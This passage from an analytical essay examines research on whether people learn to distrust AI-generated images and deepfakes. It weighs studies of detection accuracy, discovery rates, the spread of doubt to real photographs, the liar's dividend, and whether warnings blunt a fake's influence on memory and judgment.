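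Video was mostly too hard to fake during the Photoshop years. In 2007, Stavchansky could find no case in television news that had disturbed the public as much as the altered still photographs had. People who doubted a picture could therefore look for footage or other photographs of the same event. AI tools can now fake both. After Maduro's capture, this check still worked to some extent because the fakes showed him in different clothes and different places. It would not have worked if he had worn the same grey tracksuit in every fake.

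## Do viewers find out which images were fake?

People could sort the pictures of Maduro's capture by comparing them with one another. Viewers can also discover a fake by noticing a flaw, reading a fact-check or hearing about it from a friend. The adaptation argument holds only if such discoveries are common and people see many fakes, and the second condition is surprisingly hard to confirm.

### How many fakes people see

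Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI-generated images among the pictures people see. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, had already called the prevalence of edited photographs hard to estimate. They cited a global survey of photojournalists in which 25% admitted to altering the content of their photos at least sometimes, but that figure doesn't measure how many altered photographs newspaper readers saw.

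To measure the share of AI-generated images, researchers would need a random sample of what people see and a way to tell which images were AI-generated. People are poor at telling them apart, and software mistakes some real photographs for AI images. The best of the 17 automatic detectors in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* recognised 92.8% of AI images and 95.1% of real ones after the images had passed through several social media platforms. At that accuracy, it would flag 4.9% of the pictures in a feed with no AI images, and about 6.7% in a feed where 2% were AI.

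Researchers can subtract the false alarms they expect, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate they assume. If the detector's rate on this feed were 3% instead of 4.9%, the same 6.7% flag rate would mean that about 4% of the pictures were AI, rather than about 2%. The researchers also tuned the detector on images from the same collection, so its error rates on an ordinary feed would probably be different.

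Surveys are the other source of evidence. Copyleaks' *82% Admit They've Mistaken AI Images for Real* polled 3,829 US adults in October 2025, and 82% said they had mistaken an AI image for a real one. Copyleaks sells software that detects AI content, so it benefits from alarming results. Taken at face value, the poll supports Exposure and Discovery in a weak form, since most people have seen at least one convincing fake and found out about it. But it doesn't measure how often people find out, and anyone who was fooled but never found out would answer no.

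### How well people spot fakes

People are getting worse at spotting AI images by eye. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify AI images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is about 54%, close to chance.

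Accuracy in other tests varies, depending mostly on the images. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, 136 people judged images of damaged goods and similar evidence. They were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% of the time on images from the two strongest generators.

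Adrien Pavão's quiz in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* used pictures of men and women. Its 165 players averaged 54% accuracy, with a range of 26% to 87% on individual images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post such pictures online do the same.

This selection may explain some of the evidence on the other side. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that people with no training judged portraits correctly 75% to 82% of the time when the fakes came from GPT-5's image generator, released in 2025, but only about 57% of the time when they came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. Guo and colleagues point out that newer generators tend to make people look too polished, which viewers notice quickly, while the older one leaves small flaws in hair or earrings. But they didn't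 filter the generators' output, as someone who wants to deceive could do by throwing away the pictures that look too polished.

People were already poor at spotting edited photographs before AI generators made fakes harder to detect. Nightingale and colleagues showed viewers ordinary scenes, half of them altered with editing software, for example by removing links from a suspension bridge or flipping a face so that the light fell on the wrong side. In two experiments, with 707 and 659 people, they correctly judged whether a photo was altered 66% and 62% of the time. Viewers could look for as long as they liked, and typically took about half a minute per photo. In the first experiment, they located only 45% of the alterations.

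All these figures overstate how often people discover fakes in daily life. The tests tell people to look for fakes, and they also count lucky guesses. Pavão's players called 52% of the AI images "AI", but they said the same of 44% of the real ones. Suppose that a player either recognises a fake or guesses, and that guesses come out as "AI" 44% of the time. If r is the share of fakes the player really recognises, then

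0.52 = r + (1 − r) × 0.44

which gives r ≈ 0.14. On this simple model, players recognised about one fake in seven and guessed about the rest. They took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their fastest answers were close to random. People scrolling through a feed usually give each picture less time than that.

People discover some fakes because somebody acts on them. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, posted after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025. Network Rail stopped the trains until engineers had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Most pictures don't lead to an inspection. A viewer who sees a fake picture of a flood in a distant city has no reason to check it, and may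 never learn that it was fake.

### What a few discoveries teach

If a viewer sees 1,000 photographs, 100 of which are fake, and learns about only 5 of the fakes, then judging by experience the viewer will think that 0.5% of photographs are fake, when the true share is 10%. The viewer has counted the other 95 as real, which is also how the extinction model treats undiscovered fakes.

The viewer could correct the estimate if they knew they had discovered only one fake in 20, since 5 × 20 = 100. But to know this, they would have to know how many fakes they had missed.

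Viewers may not discover more fakes as fakes become more common. If 200 of the 1,000 photographs are fake a year later, but better generators mean that the viewer finds out about only 2% of them, the viewer makes 4 discoveries, one fewer than before. The share of photographs that are fake has doubled, but the share the viewer knows are fake has fallen from 0.5% to 0.4%. Anyone who cites the growing number of AI images to support the adaptation argument has to address this possibility, because the improvements that make fakes worth sharing also make them harder to discover.

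The fakes people catch are also cruder than average. Suppose 10 of the original 100 were crude, with misspelled signs or an extra finger, and the viewer caught 4 of those but only 1 of the 90 good ones. Crude pictures would then be a tenth of all the fakes but four-fifths of the ones the viewer knows about. The viewer would naturally conclude that AI images look clumsy and that a picture without obvious mistakes is probably real.

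Pavão suspects that this happens, and that people overrate their ability to spot fakes because they remember the ones they caught while the others "often pass unnoticed". Surveys of confidence fit this idea. In *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, by the market-research firm Conjointly, 42% of 301 US adults said in September 2025 that they felt confident or extremely confident of telling AI images from real ones, up from 31% in June 2023. In Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, 57% of 1,509 US adults polled in mid-2025 were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated text, images or video. TechSpot describes an Australian test of 125 people, including 36 "super recognizers" with exceptional memories for faces. Ordinary viewers barely beat chance, the super recognizers did only slightly better, and both groups were equally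 overconfident.

People who had learned from experience how often they were fooled should have become less confident over these years in their ability to spot fakes. That confidence is not the same as gut trust, and a confident person can still be suspicious. But someone who thinks they can spot fakes has a reason to believe every picture that passes their inspection.

Viewers can also mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones, and this may lower their trust as much as correctly spotting a fake would. This helps the adaptation argument. In the example, the viewer would have to dismiss about 95 of the 900 real photographs, more than one in ten, before fakes seemed as common as they really were. Pavão's players dismissed real photographs at a far higher rate, but they were playing a game about fakes. How often people make this mistake while scrolling is unknown, and it could matter as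 much as how often they catch fakes.

### Practice with and without answers

People seem to learn little from seeing fakes if they never find out which ones were fake, and in one experiment their judgments may have got worse. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023) showed four short videos about climate change, each with a different speaker, to 3,035 people in five groups: US adults, schoolteachers, school principals, middle-school students, and students at Carnegie Mellon University. People were randomly shown either the authentic video or a deepfake in which the speaker argued against their real views. They judged each video after watching it, and Doss and colleagues describe no step in which they learned the right answer.

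Doss and colleagues report that in four of their five groups, people were 13 to 47 percentage points less likely to judge the third and fourth videos correctly than the first. US adults showed no such change. These figures show only that accuracy on deepfakes fell relative to accuracy on authentic videos, which could happen if people began to answer "real" more often, the opposite of growing suspicion. The largest drops came from the smallest group, the 87 university students, and four clips in a ten-minute survey are weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that seeing fakes is enough to put people on their guard.

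Pavão's players could retake the quiz with a new draw of 20 pictures. They averaged 53.3% in their first sessions and 53.8% over all sessions, so repetition hardly helped. Pavão does not say whether the game revealed the answers, so the players may have been practising without feedback.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, participants judged images significantly more accurately after learning from a few examples, though they worked in a quiet room on a 4K display with no time limit.

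Guo and colleagues gave 524 people a fuller course, with a video and practice questions with explained answers. One group learned about flaws common to several generators, and the other learned the typical flaws of one generator. Everyone then judged new portraits, and each participant saw fakes from only one generator. The table shows the share of portraits they judged correctly, one at a time, before and after the course.

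| Generator | General course: before | General course: after | Course on this generator: before | Course on this generator: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

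The general course helped people with the three older generators, made no difference with GPT-5 and made them worse with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The specific courses helped in every case. Guo and colleagues did not test an untrained group, so some of the gains may come from practice with the task. But both groups took the same tests, so the specific courses' clear advantage on the two newest generators must come from what they taught.

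These gains seem to last. Five months later, 342 of the participants retook the final test without reviewing the course materials, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly for any generator or course. The test reused the same images, so people may have remembered some of the faces. Guo and colleagues also showed each person 20 new images, with similar results, but they had not matched the new images to the old ones and treat that comparison as only descriptive. The participants who returned may also have been more motivated than those who didn't.

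Kamali and colleagues trained 32 US intelligence analysts for half an hour on many kinds of scenes, and accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. They did not retest the analysts later. Their review of other research suggests that how people are taught matters. In one experiment, written checklists of visual clues without example pictures or feedback produced no significant improvement. Facebook's tips for spotting false news helped Americans at first, but the benefit did not last.

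A feed teaches people to spot fakes much less effectively than any of these courses. The analysts saw 57 examples in 30 minutes, and an expert pointed out what to look at. The viewer in the worked example finds out whether a picture was fake for only 5 of every 1,000 pictures, perhaps days after seeing it, and most of those 5 are crude fakes that needed little explanation. Even a prompt and accurate fact-check may leave out what a viewer should have noticed. The fact-checkers who exposed Ian Weber's picture of Maduro relied on an invisible watermark, so their readers learned that this picture was fake but not how to recognise the next one.

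## Does doubt spread from fakes to real photographs?

The Spread premise holds that people who discover fakes come to doubt photographs in general, including real ones. Writers who think this happens often cite experiments on deepfake videos. Some of these experiments show people a fake without mentioning it, some tell people that fakes exist, and some let people believe a fake and then reveal the truth. The difference matters because extinction can start only when someone discovers a fake, while a warning is enough to trigger suspicion or raise a person's estimate of how common fakes are.

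### Seeing a fake without knowing it

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed UK residents five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group of 361 people saw only genuine clips, while another 354 people saw a high-quality deepfake as the fourth clip. Without mentioning deepfakes to either group, the researchers then asked whether anything in the clips had seemed out of the ordinary. In the group that saw only genuine clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% in the group that saw the deepfake.

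A fake that nobody noticed therefore did not make people more suspicious. One deepfake among five clips is limited exposure, but the result is what truth-default theory and the extinction model both predict. Even among people who saw only genuine footage, a third thought something was odd, and the clip that both groups picked out most often was genuine.

People who had heard of deepfakes before the experiment were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but no better at detecting deepfakes. Because past awareness was measured by a survey answer, the result can't show whether hearing about deepfakes made people more suspicious without making them more discerning, or whether suspicious people are more interested in news about deepfakes.

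A 2020 experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick is often cited as evidence that deepfakes spread uncertainty. People who saw a deceptive version of a Barack Obama deepfake were more likely to be uncertain about it than people whose version came with an educational disclaimer. But Twomey, Ching and colleagues point out in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) that the experiment had no group that saw no deepfake. The uncertainty was also about the fake itself. A viewer who is unsure about a fake video is closer to the truth than one who believes it, and may trust the next genuine video as much as ever.

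### Telling people that fakes exist

Warnings have a much clearer effect. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes two experiments run in 2020. In the first, half of 1,396 Americans watched a real recording of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional treatment, and the other half watched a deepfake version of it. In the second, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose. In both experiments, half of the participants saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

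The researchers then asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised average agreement by 0.5 points for the actor's deepfake, 0.73 for the actor's real video and 0.26 for the Romney video. The table shows how the answers shifted for two of these videos.

| "This video is a deepfake" | Actor's deepfake, no warning | Actor's deepfake, warning | Romney's real clip, no warning | Romney's real clip, warning |
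|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The warning led about one more person in ten to call the video a deepfake, whether or not it was one. Participants could not tell the actor's real video from the deepfake, with or without the warning. The warning may have raised more doubt about the real video than about the deepfake, but that difference could be due to chance. The effects were about 0.2 standard deviations for the Romney video, 0.3 for the deepfake and 0.5 for the actor's real video.

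The doubt also affected what people believed about Romney. The warning cut the share who said he had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14 percentage points. The question did not mention the video, so people were less likely to be answering just to appear sceptical, though their answers still reflect considered belief rather than gut trust.

The experiments have a serious weakness as evidence that doubt spreads to a whole class of pictures. The warning appeared directly above the clip, so a sensible reader might take it as a hint about that clip. Someone who reads about deepfakes in the newspaper gets no such hint about a video a friend sends later. Ternovski and colleagues themselves caution against assuming that every kind of information about deepfakes has this effect.

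Lewis and colleagues gave a third group of 365 people a blunter warning, that at least one of the five Cruise clips was a deepfake, and asked them to pick out the fakes. Only 21.6% chose just the deepfake, while 45% chose more than one clip. Lewis and colleagues take the 45% as suggestive evidence that warnings spread scepticism to genuine videos. But poor detection alone would also lead many people to choose more than one clip. Someone who judged each clip correctly 65% of the time, a rate they take from earlier research, would have about a 69% chance of doing so. The study also has no comparison figure for the 45%, because it didn't ask the people who received no warning to pick out fakes.

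### Real faces that people called fake

The closest experiment with still photographs used faces. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) showed people 109 photographs of real faces from a research database for half a second each, and asked how attractive, beautiful, trustworthy and familiar each face was. They then told participants, falsely, that about half of the pictures were AI-generated, showed them all again, and asked participants to place each face on a scale from "fake" to "real". The 145 people in the analysis put 44% of the faces on the "fake" side, often with high confidence.

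One sentence from the researchers was thus enough to make people doubt dozens of real portraits that had no flaws left by an image generator, as base-rate learning predicts. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because someone who believed the researchers and guessed would have called 50% of the faces fake. The 44% may therefore reflect obedience more than suspicion. Makowski and colleagues reply that people would then have adjusted their answers during the task to bring the total closer to half, and that the share of "fake" answers did not change with the order of the pictures. But someone who guessed from the start would show no such change either.

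They had no control group that judged the faces without the story. They explain that such a group is difficult to set up because asking people to sort real faces from fake ones implies that some are fake. They suggest telling different groups that most of the images are real, or that most are fake, and comparing the answers. The set also contained no AI-generated faces, so the experiment measures how often people reject real photographs but cannot show whether they would have rejected fakes more often.

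Participants' opinions about how realistic AI-generated images can be did not predict how many faces they called fake. The questionnaire was not very reliable, but the result fits the case of the filmgoer who knows what computers can produce and still trusts the news. Doubt seems to depend on whether people think some of the pictures they are looking at are fake.

Believing that a face is fake may affect a person's emotional response to it as well as the answer they give. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment with real photographs in which the early emotional response to a smile largely disappeared when people believed the picture was AI-generated.

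In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, most people answered "AI" when asked about undecided cases, but the question came only after two rounds of 120 images, half of them AI-generated. Their answers may therefore be weak evidence of how they resolve doubts in everyday life.

### A news photograph that nearly half called AI

These experiments all made people think about fakes before they judged anything. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* by letting people read the news first. They randomly assigned 2,870 UK adults to read one of four versions of a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site with articles by academics. The article had either its original photograph from the agency EPA or a closely matched image made with OpenAI's DALL·E, and came with or without a line stating the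 picture's origin.

Participants then chose whether to receive a weekly newsletter from the site. Only afterwards did the researchers ask whether the image had been AI-generated.

| Picture with the article | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
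| AI image, labelled as AI | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the readers thought an authentic news photograph was synthetic. Without credits or labels, however, people called the real photograph AI-generated about as often as they did the AI image. Their d′ was about −0.04, meaning essentially no discernment, and their criterion c was about −0.09, a slight lean towards "real". People who had become generally suspicious would have leaned towards "AI-generated".

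Random guessing would produce similar numbers. Participants had to answer yes or no, with no option for "unsure", about a picture from an article they had finished reading. Many had probably not wondered about the picture until they were asked, and a person with no idea will say "AI" about half the time. But people who firmly trusted news photographs would not have had to guess about one from a reputable site. The participants had apparently formed no lasting impression that the picture was a record of the event, or one too weak to hold up when they were questioned.

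The credit and the label helped only a little. With both in place, d′ rose to about 0.22, while c, which measures people's overall leaning, stayed almost the same at −0.07. So the agency's credit led a few more people to accept the real photograph, and the label led a few more to recognize the AI image. Half of those who saw a label stating that DALL·E had made the picture still said it was not AI-generated.

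Adena and colleagues' main conclusion is that people's beliefs about an image's origin matter more than its actual origin. Demand for the newsletter barely differed between the four versions, but people who thought the image was AI-generated wanted the newsletter about 10 percentage points less often than people who thought it was real, even when the photograph was authentic. They also rated the site's accuracy, trustworthiness and quality 0.45 to 0.8 standard deviations lower, depending on the estimate used. If the belief caused the whole gap in demand, mistaken doubts about the real photograph would have reduced sign-ups by almost five per hundred readers.

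The study randomly assigned the picture and label people saw, but not what they believed about the picture. The small differences between the four versions are therefore experimental results, while the 10-point gap is a correlation. Readers who already distrusted the media may have been more likely both to say "AI" and to refuse the newsletter, and readers who found the article poor may have concluded that its picture was probably artificial too. Either explanation could account for part of the gap.

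Adena and colleagues tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, which uses only the part of people's beliefs that the experimenters shifted at random. The AI label had raised "AI" answers by 5.8 points and the agency credit had lowered them by 4.3, a combined shift of about 10 points. People who said "AI" because of this shift rated the site as less credible, which suggests that the belief lowers credibility. The estimate for newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

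The method works only if the label and the credit influenced readers in no other way. An agency credit may make a site look professional even to a reader who never doubted the photograph. The researchers also asked participants whether the site's image was AI-generated before asking them to rate the site, and that question may have made them doubt an image they had not doubted while reading the article.

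One reader in the experiment saw the label under the AI image and wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." This reader's doubt spread from the picture to the text beside it and to the site that published it. The adaptation argument depends on doubt spreading from one picture to other pictures, but the researchers did not ask about any others. A reader who has lost faith in The Conversation may still trust photographs in the newspapers they like.

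### Learning that one was fooled

The adaptation argument depends on people discovering that something was fake, and Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) tested the effect of that discovery directly in *After Deception*. They gave 951 people in Germany a real or deepfaked news item as audio, video or 360-degree video. They measured how credible participants found audiovisual media in general and how well participants thought they could tell real media from fake. Then they revealed whether the item was fake and measured both again.

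In all three formats, the media's credibility fell among people who had just learned that they had been deceived, but not among those who had received genuine news. This is the best evidence for the Spread premise, because the question concerned media in general and the comparison group rules out people simply growing more critical when asked twice. The reveal also affected people's confidence in their own ability to spot fakes, even in the group that had received genuine news, so raising the subject seems to have been enough to change that confidence.

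The experiment measured considered belief rather than gut trust, because people reported their opinion of a whole category. They also had an obvious reason to sound warier after being fooled, and they may have resented the researchers. A more direct test would be to reveal the deception, then show people ordinary photographs without mentioning fakes and see whether they hesitated.

Discovering one fake might also not be enough to spread doubt outside a laboratory. In Slattery and Tiedge's older experiment with staged television scenes, ratings fell only when more than one story carried a label.

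Learning the truth about fakes does not always make people doubt real pictures. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people studied a few example images between two rounds of testing. They recognised 42.1% of AI images in the first round and 55.9% in the second, and the share of real images they accepted also rose, from 77.5% to 81.9%. Discernment (d′) almost doubled, from 0.56 to 1.06, while response bias (c) moved only from −0.48 to −0.38. Some of the gain may have come from practice, but if doubt spread automatically from known fakes to everything else, people should have rejected more real images.

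The two results are compatible. People who study examples learn what distinguishes a fake, and can use that to recognize real pictures as well as fake ones. The German participants learned only that they had been wrong. A fact-check that relies on an invisible watermark also doesn't teach readers how to recognize a fake, so it may be more likely to spread doubt than a course that explains what to look for.

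### Calling a real recording fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing true evidence as fake. Such dismissals should become easier as the public learns more about fakes. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to questions about police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". He could cast doubt on the pictures without showing that any particular one was fake.

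Ordinary users also dismiss real footage as fake, even when they have nothing to hide. Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. A deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering did appear on a hacked news site that March, and he quickly exposed it. But much of the misinformation in the tweets came from people who called real footage a deepfake. Some believed that deepfakes had replaced world leaders who had died. In June, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna reported deepfake video calls impersonating the mayor of Kyiv, but what they saw was probably a montage of clips from an earlier interview.

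The tweets show that people sometimes extend doubt about fakes to real footage, but not how often. Twomey and colleagues searched for tweets that contained the word "deepfake" together with Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine. Someone who believed a genuine video from Kyiv had no reason to use the word, so the search could not find them.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from claiming that real scandals are fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults either read a report or watched a recording of real scandals in which politicians had made offensive remarks. The politician then either gave no response or claimed that the story was fake, in words the researchers had written. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

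Both versions of the claim worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across four experiments. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims even worked on supporters of the other party, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain the effect.

The two claims mostly failed against video. Two of the experiments included video, which gives four tests, and only one showed a gain: in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this gain, including the recent midterm elections and growing awareness of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment, in February 2021. But if awareness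 had been the reason, the claim that nobody can be sure what is true should have benefited most, and it still did not raise support.

This looks hard to reconcile with the warnings that led people to doubt Romney's genuine clip. The difference may lie in who raises the doubt and when. Ternovski and colleagues warned viewers before they watched, and had no stake in what viewers concluded. The politician denied the recording after people had seen it, and had the most to gain from the denial. A warning can therefore lower viewers' trust even if they reject a self-serving denial.

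Claiming that a story is fake may not help a politician much more than an ordinary denial. When Schiff and colleagues compared the two, the claim of misinformation raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more, a difference that could be due to chance. A fact-check could cancel the gain. A false claim of misinformation also did not lower people's trust in the media, compared with no response from the politician. So a single false claim can protect a lying politician from a written story without making the audience trust the press less.

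None of these experiments tested still photographs, which lie somewhere between a written report and a video. The results are also from 2022. Now that anyone can generate convincing footage, a politician's claim that a video is a deepfake is more plausible, and repeating the experiment might give a different result.

### Whether the doubt lasts

Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. They found the early results inconclusive, partly because many experiments did not compare deepfakes with other forms of misinformation. They also recorded the delay between showing people a deepfake and measuring its effect, and found that many of the studies measured it immediately.

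The experiments on warnings have the same gap. Ternovski and colleagues measured doubt within minutes, and list how quickly it fades as a question for later research. Doubt that depends on a trigger should fade sooner than doubt that comes from a higher estimate of how common fakes are, though seeing ordinary pictures for days might lower that estimate again.

Ternovski and colleagues also suggest that laboratory experiments could understate the effect, because people elsewhere may hear about deepfakes repeatedly, and each new report could renew their doubt before it has faded. They would then be wary most of the time, even if no fake had ever fooled them. Their trust in photographs would depend less on how many fakes were circulating than on how often the news mentioned deepfakes.

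## Does knowing that an image is fake change the gut response?

The Depth premise is that the doubt people express about pictures eventually reaches their first impressions too. No study has tested this by following viewers for years. Researchers have instead tested whether people still respond to a picture as if it were real when they know it is fake.

This question bears on the premise only indirectly. If labeling a picture as fake doesn't weaken the impression it gives, a general awareness that fakes exist will probably have even less effect on how people respond to unlabeled pictures. But people read a label in seconds, while the adaptation argument is about years of experience, and Gendler's aliefs respond much more to experience than to information. Gut trust could therefore still change slowly even if labels don't change it.

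### Photographs that altered memories

In 2002 Kimberley Wade and three colleagues used false photographs to create false memories of childhood. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) did something similar with public events, showing Italians either a genuine photograph of a peaceful protest in Rome or a version with added signs of unrest. People who saw the doctored version remembered the protest as more violent, with more damage and injuries and even deaths. They also said they would be less eager to join such a demonstration.

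Frenda and colleagues (2013) invented political events. One photograph showed President Obama shaking hands with the former Iranian president, and another showed President Bush on holiday with a baseball star after Hurricane Katrina. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the false events, especially events that suited their politics. Nothing in the Bush photograph showed when it was taken, so only the caption linked it to the hurricane.

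The participants had no particular reason to doubt these pictures. Sacchi and colleagues thought it was crucial that the pictures looked authentic, because people don't immediately reject a picture that looks real and so go on to elaborate on what they saw. If that is right, exposing a photograph as fake should remove most of its influence.

### Protesters who weren't there

In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash tested this in three experiments with British adults. In the first, 203 people saw a photograph from the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. Two of the three groups saw a version in which a graphic artist had added anti-Olympic placards and riot police, and had made the runner look worried instead of jubilant. For one of those two groups, a prominent note in the corner read "This image has been Photoshopped".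 The photograph then disappeared, and participants answered questions about the relay from memory, including how many in every thousand spectators had come to protest.

The second experiment, with 174 people, used a photograph of Prince William and Kate Middleton driving past the crowds at their 2011 wedding. This time there was no note, but one of the two doctored versions was deliberately bad, with some added objects in the wrong size or colour and a police motorcycle missing its front wheel. The third experiment, with 217 people, used the same event and an even cruder fake. It also included questions about policing to mislead anyone trying to guess its purpose. Nash excluded five people who seemed to have guessed it anyway.

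The table gives the median estimate of protesters per thousand spectators, with the average in brackets. The averages are much higher because a few people gave very large numbers.

| Experiment | Genuine photo | Convincing fake | Exposed fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay | 5 (33) | 35 (68) | 10 (59), with the note |
| Royal wedding | 3 (17) | 11 (62) | 10 (46), badly made |
| Royal wedding, repeated | 10 (29) | 20 (78) | 10 (60), badly made |

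Both convincing and exposed fakes raised the estimates in all three experiments. The effects were medium-sized for this question, although the paper's abstract describes the effects as small. Pooled across the experiments, convincing fakes raised estimates by 0.70 standard deviations and exposed fakes by 0.50. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.20 difference runs from zero to 0.40, so the difference could just barely be due to chance. Exposing the fake may have removed more than a quarter of its effect, or none of it.

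The groups differed on only three of nine questions in the first experiment, three of ten in the second and two of nine in the third. When Nash combined the experiments, the fakes also raised estimates of how many people had been arrested, but they had no reliable effect on whether people would attend or protest against a similar event. The strongest effect was on answers about protesters, whom the artist had added to the pictures.

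People in the experiments could not tell from the note or the clumsy editing which details were false, and this weakness matters for the Depth premise. Someone who noticed the motorcycle with no front wheel could reasonably conclude that an editor had pasted police into a real photograph of a wedding with real protesters. Newspapers had also speculated about protests before both events, so the added details were plausible. In a small pilot study, 27 of 32 people could repeat the gist of the note, but some may have thought it referred to the colours.

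Nash took the idea of a label from research on fashion photographs. Slater and colleagues (2012) found that women who saw digitally idealised photographs of models reported greater body satisfaction when the photographs were labelled as altered. Other experiments, some by the same researchers, have found little or no benefit. These results are only loosely related to gut trust. A woman who knows that software slimmed a model's waist may still compare herself with the picture, much as she might with a painting, so a label's failure to make her feel better doesn't show that she takes the waist for a real one.

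### Confessions after a warning

Warnings before deepfake videos are a stricter test, because viewers are told outright that the footage is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes experiments using footage of John Carter, a fictional local official played by an actor. Carter appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. The researchers put another actor's face on the footage to make a deepfake. In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake after a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Another 100 saw a version of the original in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

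Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average was 0.87 among those who saw the deepfake after the warning and −0.40 among those who couldn't hear the confession. Of those who were warned, 53% judged Carter guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. Only 13% cited the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

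The second experiment, with 275 people, added the real confession and a group without a warning. The third, with 223 people, used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who confesses that someone saw her eating a burger. The table shows the share of people who judged the person guilty because of the video.

| Person confessing | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, warning | Real video, no warning | Real video, false warning |
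|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (second experiment) | 86.5% | 47.1% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Influencer (third experiment) | 87.5% | 56.0% | 83.3% | 78.9% |

In the second experiment, the warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake video's effect on guilt ratings. Compared with the version that hid the confession, the deepfake raised the average rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with one.

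Among people who said they believed the video was fake, 54% in the first experiment still judged Carter guilty because of it, as did 45% in the second and 50% in the third. These groups are small, between 30 and 52 people, and they seem to include anyone who answered "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake, and who therefore still thought the confession might be real.

A general warning that deepfakes exist didn't make people more likely to say the video was a deepfake, but it cut their average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73. A sceptic about the Depth premise would expect people to say that a video could be fake and then rely on it anyway, but these participants relied on it less even though they were no more likely to call it fake. Asking them only whether the video was a deepfake would not have revealed this change.

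A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Some then saw a deepfake of a supposed witness saying on a podcast that the driver was a local politician, Christian Whittaker. A warning made people much more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it only partly reduced their belief that Whittaker was guilty. In both experiments, people who saw the warning and the deepfake still rated Whittaker as guiltier than people who saw no video did.

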